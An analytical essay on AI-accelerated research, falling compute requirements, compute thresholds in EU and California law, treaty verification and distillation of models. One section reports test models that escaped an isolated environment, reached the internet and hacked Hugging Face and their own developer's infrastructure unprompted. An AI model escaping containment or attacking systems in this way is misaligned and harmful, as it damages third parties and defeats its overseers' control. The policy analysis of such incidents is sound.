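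### AI systems as researchers

According to the model of Whitfill and colleagues, capability can't accelerate for long unless compute grows faster. In November 2026 METR reported a possible counterexample. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

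The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, and other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers cannot check it.

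A twofold acceleration in capability progress implies a much larger increase in research labour if experiments matter too. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before, because training compute also contributes to capability and did not speed up. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research effort is the square root of their product. With compute on its old trend, labour would have had to grow by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Because ideas also get harder to find, she suggests that the increase may now be about tenfold.

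Kwa started from the other end, with the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. It had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI didn't help with anything else, their output would have risen by √8, or 2.8×. He then applied a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

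With compute unchanged, 2.8 times the labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa's own central estimate for researchers is about 2.5×, and he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Both calculations depend on how experiment compute changed, but METR's finding covers only training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that once AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. If Anthropic increased experiment compute in proportion to that speedup, then under Greenblatt's weights labour would account for only 55% of the gain that METR attributes to AI, or 44% of the whole acceleration. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. The rest would disappear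 if the company could not add chips.

His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders probably can't see the figures that could test it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's finding also concerns a company whose supply of chips was growing.

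With a fixed stock of chips, AIs doing research would have to share the chips with their own experiments. But if better algorithms kept cutting the cost of running models to about a third each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the same chips could do three times as much AI research work every year. On Greenblatt's formula, research effort would then grow by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.8, each year. By comparison, Kwa calculates that tripling compute, which now happens every year, raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6.

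So AI labour could replace the growth in chips, provided that labour and compute are reasonably good substitutes. If σ were 0.5, as in the earlier table, no amount of AI labour could more than double research effort. The 3× rate also comes from research, so it might fall during a freeze. More basically, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers see early signs that it soon could.

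### Getting more from each experiment

AI could also help by choosing better experiments, so that researchers learn more from each one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. An AI model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours of computation on one H100. The study compared the AI models with the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts.

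Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, matching the experts' score with 2.3 times less computing time (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. When the stock of chips is fixed, such a gain is close to having more chips. If it carried over to the experiments that matter at a large developer, AI could offset several years of missing hardware growth.

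There are reasons to expect less. The tasks give quick, clear feedback, while many questions about frontier models take large runs to answer. The experiments also ran one after another on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn stress that a 2.3× gain means finishing sooner on the same hardware, not needing less of it. The models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. AI has become much faster at reaching a level that experts can reach, but its progress beyond that level has been steadier.

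TasteVal also gives the models a problem to solve, whereas researchers have to decide which problems are worth solving. METR recently asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers short of chips need good judgement about what to try, which is the skill for which evidence of AI ability is weakest.

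### What developers report

Google DeepMind has made mixed statements about whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

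The company may have changed its view in those weeks, or the two statements may be about different things, since AI can contribute a lot to a company's progress without making that progress faster than before. Either way, Google DeepMind's example is a reason not to assume that every developer has accelerated as much as Anthropic.

Anthropic does not treat chips as replaceable. Jared Kaplan, who wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are compatible because a company can keep its final training runs fairly small and still use many chips to find the methods that make small runs sufficient. If compute seems to have become less important in training, companies may have shifted it to research, where a freeze would still affect it.

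Chinese developers already work with much less compute than Anthropic, which spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI also notes that having less compute makes experiments harder to run. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, rents Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

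Moonshot's estimate is the closest thing to a developer's own forecast of research under a compute limit, and in it progress slows but does not stop. It is an imperfect guide to a worldwide freeze. Moonshot would lose chips it now uses for both final training runs and experiments, whereas developers in a freeze would keep the chips they have. But Moonshot could also keep learning from foreign companies whose compute was still growing, while the leading developers in a worldwide freeze would have nobody ahead of them to learn from and would have to make every discovery through experiments on the chips they already owned.

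## How efficiency gains carry capable models below compute thresholds

With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would probably keep finding better algorithms, but more slowly. Whether this defeats a compute threshold depends on how long those improvements take to bring the compute needed for a dangerous capability below the threshold.

### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP to train today and the requirement falls by a factor of a each year. After t years it is C/a^t. The capability reaches a threshold T when C/a^t = T, so the crossing time is

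t = ln(C/T) / ln(a)

Only the ratio of C to T matters. For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, three of the published rates give these times:

| Falls to | H100s needed for a 100-day run | 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3.3 years |

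The chip counts assume 40% utilisation. The first row is the EU's threshold, and the second is the cap in the international agreement that Forethought discusses. By the third row, inspectors would be looking for three chips, fewer than a standard server holds.

The threefold rate is near the slow end, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the best-known training estimates near it are misleading. The sixfold rate is the 2025 benchmark estimate by Ho and colleagues. The sixteenfold rate, for catch-up progress, is the most relevant to a threshold but also the least certain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the rate for the coming year at about 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The fall from 10^26 to 10^25 takes 3.3 years at 2× and about five months at 200×.

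The times in the bottom row are probably too short, because the formula assumes that a method cuts compute by the same factor in runs of every size. A run of 10^26 FLOP could train a model with 1 trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. A run of 10^22 FLOP would have to match that model with a hundredth as many parameters and tokens, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

The formula is also hard to use for setting policy, because nobody knows C for a dangerous capability until a developer has trained a model that has it. Even then, the developer may be the only one who knows.

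### What a hardware stall changes

Compute thresholds count operations, so as long as algorithms improve at the same rate, chip prices do not affect when the compute needed for a given capability falls below a threshold.

Chips affect who can pay for the run. If a dollar buys h times as much computation each year, the cost of a capability falls by a factor of a × h per year, and a hundredfold fall takes ln(100)/ln(a × h) years. Based on Epoch AI's figures, h is about 1.4 to 1.5.

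| Algorithmic progress | Hundredfold fall in cost, chips improving 1.4× a year | The same in a chip stall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 3.2 years | 4.2 years | 12 months |
| 6× a year | 2.2 years | 2.6 years | 5 months |
| 16× a year | 1.5 years | 1.7 years | 2 months |

Using 1.5 instead only changes the first figure to 3.1 years. The chips for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $760 million at 2025 prices. A hundredfold fall would cut that to $7.6 million, which a start-up could raise. A chip stall would delay this by a year at most, and by much less if algorithms improve quickly.

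A complete freeze in compute could matter far more, because it would slow the algorithms themselves. In the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, if compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold before the freeze, efficiency rises over the next t years by a factor of

(1 + 1.61 × λ × t)^(0.78/λ)

where λ is how strongly research depends on compute. A tenfold gain takes 1.8 years on the old trend. In the freeze it takes 4.2 years if λ is 0.5 and about 11 years if λ is 1. The ten-thousandfold gain needed to reach 10^22 would take centuries in either case.

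That model leaves out labour supplied by AI systems. If they supplied enough to keep efficiency doubling every year, the tenfold gain would take 3.3 years. Followers could also keep catching up for a while by copying methods that the leading developers had already found and kept secret. But on any of these assumptions, thresholds lose effectiveness faster when compute is growing, as it was in 2026, than they would in the stall the argument assumes.

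### Why the leaders can stay above a threshold

Better algorithms also help the developers who have the most compute. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish an access effect, where more developers can afford to reach a given capability, from a performance effect, where every developer gets a better model from the compute it already has.

If one developer trains with 10^26 FLOP and another with 10^24, the hundredfold difference in compute corresponds to 0.168 × ln 100, or 0.77 units, on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues. That is about three quarters of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year for both, each gains 0.30 units a year. After 2.6 years the smaller developer reaches the larger one's starting point, but the larger one has also gained 0.77 units, so the gap between them is unchanged.

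Thresholds may still catch the most capable models, because new capabilities, including dangerous ones, should appear first in the largest training runs, which regulators already monitor. Governments would then have some warning before efficiency gains brought those capabilities below the threshold. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP turned out to be able to help someone make a biological weapon, governments would have perhaps 1.7 to 2.6 years before developers with a hundredth of the compute could match it. They could use that time to screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile vaccines.

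The case is weaker for a capability that is dangerous at a fixed level. A model that can help make a weapon can still do so when much better models exist. Better models also help defenders, which may shrink the older model's advantage, but defenders have to install the defences, and some take longer than two years. So the performance effect gives governments notice of a danger but doesn't stop it from spreading.

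The case also assumes that leading developers keep training with very large runs. A stall wouldn't change that by itself. A company that trains with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would still have the chips to do so, and a fixed threshold would still apply. But a developer only has to stay ahead of its competitors, and it can do that with a smaller run if its methods are good enough. It may even prefer a smaller run, because that frees chips for experiments or for serving customers.

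### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that it had been training capable models below compute thresholds. Kaplan put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 FLOP, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities. Many took considerably less compute than that.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. California's law also counts those stages toward its compute threshold. If the figure had covered only pre-training, the models' total compute might have exceeded that threshold.

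Anthropic has not said which models were below 10^26, how far below they were, or how precise the arithmetic was. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report on the disclosure in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*Liberty Times*), notes that the company also hasn't said which algorithms it used or how much each contributed.

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute behind frontier models, argues in the LessWrong thread that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He thinks several versions of Opus were probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models may well have exceeded that. His earlier guess for Opus 4 shows how far off outside estimates can be. He first estimated that its initial training used 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, roughly the work of 50,000 H100s. He now thinks 25,000 H100s, 16-bit arithmetic and a smaller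 model are more likely.

If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under California's law, because one training run above 10^26 FLOP is enough to qualify. But the law also uses that threshold to define a frontier model, so a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP is exempt from the duties for frontier models, however capable it is. A developer whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under the law, even if one of those models was the most capable in the world.

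The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is more likely to cover such models, since a model can use considerably less than 10^26 FLOP and still exceed it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that a frontier model has fallen below the EU's threshold.

Anthropic had already proposed in June 2026 that the threshold for models from large developers be cut to a tenth of its current level, the *Liberty Times* reports, which would bring it to 10^25, the same as the EU's. By the crossing-time formula, a tenfold cut makes up for 2.1 years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year, 1.3 years at sixfold and ten months at sixteenfold. California will review its definitions every year from 2027, and if it knew the annual efficiency gain, a, it could keep up by dividing the threshold by a at each review.

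Lowering the compute threshold need not burden small companies much, because the heaviest duties in the state laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A lower threshold would also cover more of Anthropic's own models, which is some reason to take the proposal seriously.

The disclosure is the best evidence so far for the argument's third premise. It shows that models at or near the frontier can be trained below the compute threshold in three state laws, but not that those models are dangerous. It also covers a period when chips were improving and Anthropic was buying many more of them, so a hardware stall played no part.

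### The Hugging Face incident and California's law

California's law had already failed to cover a serious incident in July 2026, though the compute threshold was not necessarily the reason. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Nobody had told them to target the company. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were taking cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

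OpenAI disclosed the hack itself, though it did not have to. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside the state's rules on disclosure and enforcement. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and those did not trigger the law either. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the OpenAI hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

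"Reporting threshold" more likely refers to the law's definition of a critical safety incident than to the compute threshold. Most of the incidents the definition lists involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, and the hack caused none of these. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's models were being tested at the time, though the purpose of the test was not to have them escape and attack another company.

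OpenAI's later requests fit this reading. It wants the law to cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development. None of these changes would extend the law to models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' training compute, so outsiders can't rule out that the two models were also below the threshold. But if the harm definition excluded the hack, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would have made no difference.

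Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the two problems separately. They list which companies to cover as one of the choices California must make in implementing the law, and they also say the state needs enough information about serious incidents.

In November, California published recommendations that address both to some extent, with advice from an expert group convened under an executive order from Governor Newsom. They call for wider incident reporting and for independent testing during training as well as after release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also call for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature applied those standards to every company, the size of a training run would no longer determine whether a developer had any duties, though it might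 still determine how many. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit AI systems that design their own successors. These are proposals, and the threshold in force is still 10^26.

### When compute rules become infeasible

An agreement to stop dangerous AI development must catch nearly all the models it targets, whereas a reporting law can miss some and still be useful. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines such an agreement, under which states ban training runs above a threshold, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and check that their rivals do the same.

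Such a regime works only while training an advanced model requires a large cluster that inspectors are monitoring, and any model that someone can train below the threshold is harmless. Barnett's broad definition of a dangerous model includes models that could cause a catastrophe directly, as well as weaker ones that could substantially help to develop such a model or be modified into one. This breadth lowers C, which leaves less time before the crossing.

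Algorithmic progress threatens both conditions. Once dangerous models can be trained with less compute than the threshold, states have to lower it. They can do that by agreement, but a lower threshold is useful only if they can also detect every cluster capable of exceeding it. As the threshold falls, they have to track smaller clusters, which are much more numerous than large ones. Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible eventually if algorithms keep improving, for instance if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

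He gives no date for this, but he puts algorithmic progress at 3× to 60× a year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. A consumer card with a tenth of an H100's speed, running for a year at 40% utilisation, performs about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. If chips stopped improving, the training requirement would fall to that level in about ten years at 3× a year, or a little under three years at 60×. If cards also became 1.4 times as fast each year, it would take about eight years at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and two and a half at the faster.

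The card might not have enough memory for the job, and the formula is least reliable over such a large drop in required compute. But monitoring would become impractical long before a single card was enough. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s can perform about 1.2 × 10^24 operations in a year. The requirement would fall to that level in 4.0 years if efficiency improved 3× a year, 2.4 years at 6× and 1.6 years at 16×.

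If developers learn to train one model across many separate sites, they could also combine hidden clusters that are each below the size inspectors look for. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring starts. Internet providers could watch for suspicious data transfers, though a competent adversary might disguise them. Each of these measures makes the regime more intrusive.

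Recovering from a failure would also be very hard. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, but loss of control over hardware as only difficult to reverse. A dangerous model is no easier to withdraw once it has spread. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The largest open models are files of about a terabyte, which anyone can copy, and no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A treaty therefore has to prevent the first dangerous training run, so the shortest plausible time before such a run could fall below the compute threshold matters more than the average.

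Barnett wants governments to act early and keep the option of restraint open, because nobody can tell when the point of no return will come. He does not argue that it has already passed.

### The dispute over treaties that verify compute

A day after Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN asked on LessWrong whether that point had arrived, with reference to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in the summer of 2026 (covered in Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). As backslashN describes it, Plan A assumes that governments can safely let everyone see new algorithms because they would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Development would have to finish before unmonitored chips became dangerous. backslashN argues that if frontier models already take less than 10^26 FLOP, that point may be close or already here.

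Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which Anthropic did not disclose. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, and that methods found since then make training about three times as efficient. If so, someone using the newest methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match the later Fable 5.2. He says Anthropic has delayed training its next larger model to January 2027, and guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That would be fifteen times the threshold in the state laws, as the performance effect predicts.

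Nesov is right that a figure for most Claude models is weak evidence about the most dangerous ones. But even his numbers leave only a small margin. About 8,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation could perform 10^26 operations in a year. Those 8,000 chips are little more than 1% of the number that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. If the compute requirement then fell sixfold a year, about 220 chips would be enough two years later, or about 890 if it fell threefold a year.

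Another contributor, 2001zhaozhao, drew the more limited conclusion that if covert projects are easier than Plan A's designers assumed, a pause can still work but can't last as long. The arithmetic supports this. If the designers thought a dangerous model took three times as much compute as it does, the pause must be ln(3)/ln(a) years shorter, where a is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. That is one year if efficiency improves threefold a year, seven months at sixfold and five months at sixteenfold. An error of that size would not ruin a plan with ten years to spare, though it would hurt one that needs every month.

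2001zhaozhao also suggests that Anthropic's results show algorithmic advances are easier than people thought. This would do more damage, because raising a shortens the whole period. If the true rate is sixfold and the designers planned for threefold, a pause they expected to last ten years would last about six. Under Plan A, covert projects would also get each new method as soon as its inventors shared it, without having to rediscover it. The designers could regain some time by limiting compute for experiments as well as for training, since that would slow the discovery of new methods.

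## Distillation: copying capability from a stronger model

A developer with little compute can improve its model without waiting for better algorithms, by training it on the output of a stronger model. This is called distillation, and the two models are called the student and the teacher. Distillation weakens the link between a model's training compute and its capability, because much of the compute behind the student's skills was used to train the teacher.

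### Learning from probabilities, answers and reasoning

The original method uses the teacher's probabilities. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 90%, "Sydney" 8% and everything else 2%. The developer runs the same text through both models and adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −Σ p(v) ln q(v)

where p(v) and q(v) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v, and the sum runs over every token the models know. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The student therefore learns the right answer and also which wrong answers are nearly right. But the developer needs the full set of probabilities for each token, which in practice means having the teacher's weights (its trained parameters). This method mostly suits companies that are shrinking their own models or working from open-weight ones.

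The second method uses only the teacher's written answers. The developer sends the teacher questions, collects the replies and fine-tunes the student to predict them. The sum then reduces to −ln q for the one token the teacher wrote, so the student learns less from each token, but anyone with a paid account can do it. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

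Developers can also train on reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers. The final answer to a hard problem may be a single number, from which a student model learns almost nothing about how to solve the next one. American companies therefore tend to hide the full trace and show a summary. In 2026 Anthropic tested how well this protects a model from being copied. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that students trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while students trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the trace makes copying less effective, but a student can still learn a lot from the summary.

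### What the DeepSeek-R1 students cost

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, together with several smaller models distilled from it. It used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned existing open models on them, including four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI puts the examples at around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. For the student with 32 billion parameters, the compute was roughly

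writing the examples: 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^20 FLOP

one pass of training: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

The first line uses the 37 billion parameters that R1 activates for each token. Together the two steps take about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about a month at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 3,000 times as much.

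The comparison is a little unfair because the student had already been trained on a large scale. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter version, almost as much as R1. About 1,000 H100s would need 100 days to do that much computation. Distillation took little compute because it added one skill, reasoning at length, to a model that already had most of the knowledge it needed. DeepSeek had developed that skill in R1 through reinforcement learning, where many attempts fail, while the students trained only on the finished examples.

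| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and AIME is harder. Even the smallest student model did well on MATH, but scores on the other two tests fell steeply as the students got smaller.

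### Whose compute counts

R1 and its students each took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so none of them tests a legal threshold, but a larger teacher would. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 500 billion active parameters using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every threshold now in law. It then trains a student with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which the teacher generated. To get that 1 trillion, the company had the teacher generate 10 trillion tokens and discarded the rest.

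| What the regulator counts | Student's total |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The same, plus writing the answers it trained on | 7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The same, plus writing the discarded answers | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

The student model is below every threshold on the first two counts, above the EU's on the third, and above all of them on the fourth.

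The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adopt the third count. Providers should include the compute used to generate synthetic data, even data they discarded, but not the compute that trained the teacher. Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data is also exempt, because a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public text. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission says that it will base its enforcement on them and that the list of exemptions may change.

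The rule about synthetic data matters mostly for companies that distil their own models on a large scale. Relative to the student's own training, the extra compute is

(2 × P_T × D_T) / (6 × P_S × D_S) = (P_T / 3P_S) × (D_T / D_S)

where P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's active parameters, D_T is the number of tokens the teacher wrote and D_S the number the student trained on. In the example this comes to 1.67. An outsider who collected 100 billion tokens from the same teacher would add only 1.7%. Outsiders would also struggle to do the calculation, since they rarely know how large a commercial teacher is.

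The rules leave a wider gap for companies that fine-tune somebody else's model. The guidelines count the compute that went into any existing weights a developer builds on. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's work on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 0.03% of that model's original training compute. A company could therefore use a much stronger model to teach an open model new skills without taking on any of a provider's duties.

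California's law counts both a model's original training run and later modifications, but it mentions neither synthetic data nor teacher models. On an ordinary reading, a student trained from scratch on a teacher's answers is not a modification of the teacher. New York dropped its clause on distilled models when it amended its law. All three US state laws would therefore probably count only the 6 × 10^24 FLOP in the first row. Even under the Commission's method, the student would be far below 10^26 FLOP.

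Adding the teacher's compute would close this gap but cover far too many models. Every student of a frontier model would exceed the threshold, even one as weak as the smallest Qwen student, which solved fewer than a third of the AIME problems. New York's dropped clause avoided that by covering only distillation that cost more than $5 million, but it would have missed a month-long run on one H100, which costs a tiny fraction of that. Distillation breaks the assumption behind a compute threshold, and changing what counts toward the threshold doesn't fully fix the problem.

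### How far behind students stay

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference. It considered better research, copying published methods and distillation, and found distillation the most promising. Its guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

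The evidence behind that guess is patchy. Going by GPQA Diamond, distilling R1 into Qwen saved several times the pre-training compute, and going by MATH it saved a factor of hundreds or more. With results that far apart, neither test is a good guide to general ability. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, but it also had other improvements. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than their parent models. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models often do worse on questions that depend on remembering facts. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

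A student model can still beat its teacher on some benchmarks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that Moonshot trained it partly on data extracted from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so Fable 5's true lead may be larger. If Moonshot did distill Fable 5, it still had to train a very large model, since K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

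Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. The three agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap with American models had narrowed. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The agencies' evidence is imprecise in at least one place. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models used to train DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models more than six months after R1, so they can only have helped with later versions. The agencies have better support for their claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data.

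### If nobody trains a stronger teacher

Student models depend on somebody else to train a better teacher model. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University themselves warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

The gap between open and closed models fits this pattern. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one leading developer jumps ahead with a new approach, and others then work out what it did and catch up. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months since January 2026. If the leaders stopped training new models, followers could probably close much of that gap within months, provided they kept their own compute. After that, they would have little left to gain from distillation, and further progress would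 have to come from their own research.

So distillation speeds up the spread of a capability that already exists, but only by a fixed amount, because training on the same teacher again would not bring the same saving again. If distillation cuts the compute needed to match a model to a fifth, a capability would fall below a compute threshold ln(5)/ln(a) years sooner, where a is the factor by which algorithms improve each year. That is 1.5 years if algorithms improve threefold a year and 0.9 years if they improve sixfold. The faster catch-up rates already include some distillation, so adding this gain to them would count some of it twice.

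An exception arises when a developer can check answers automatically, as in mathematics or programming. The developer can have the teacher attempt a problem many times, then train the student on only the correct solutions, which are better than the teacher's usual work. The improvement comes from the extra computation and checking, and a developer could also get it using its own model.

Distillation can copy only capabilities that an existing model has, and neither a hardware stall nor a ban on large training runs would change that. A dangerous capability is therefore harder for a government to contain once a model with that capability is in use. A ban would leave existing models running, and outsiders could go on learning from them. A stall would also make distillation more attractive, because small student models need less compute to run, so a fixed stock of chips could serve more people.

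### What the teacher's owner can see

Fine-tuning a student takes too little compute for a regulator to notice. Collecting the training data is much more visible, at least to the company that runs the teacher. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting data from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

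A single distillation request may not look suspicious, but Anthropic noticed a pattern across many of them. Accounts with synchronised timing or shared payment methods were sending very large numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few valuable skills. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It found MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

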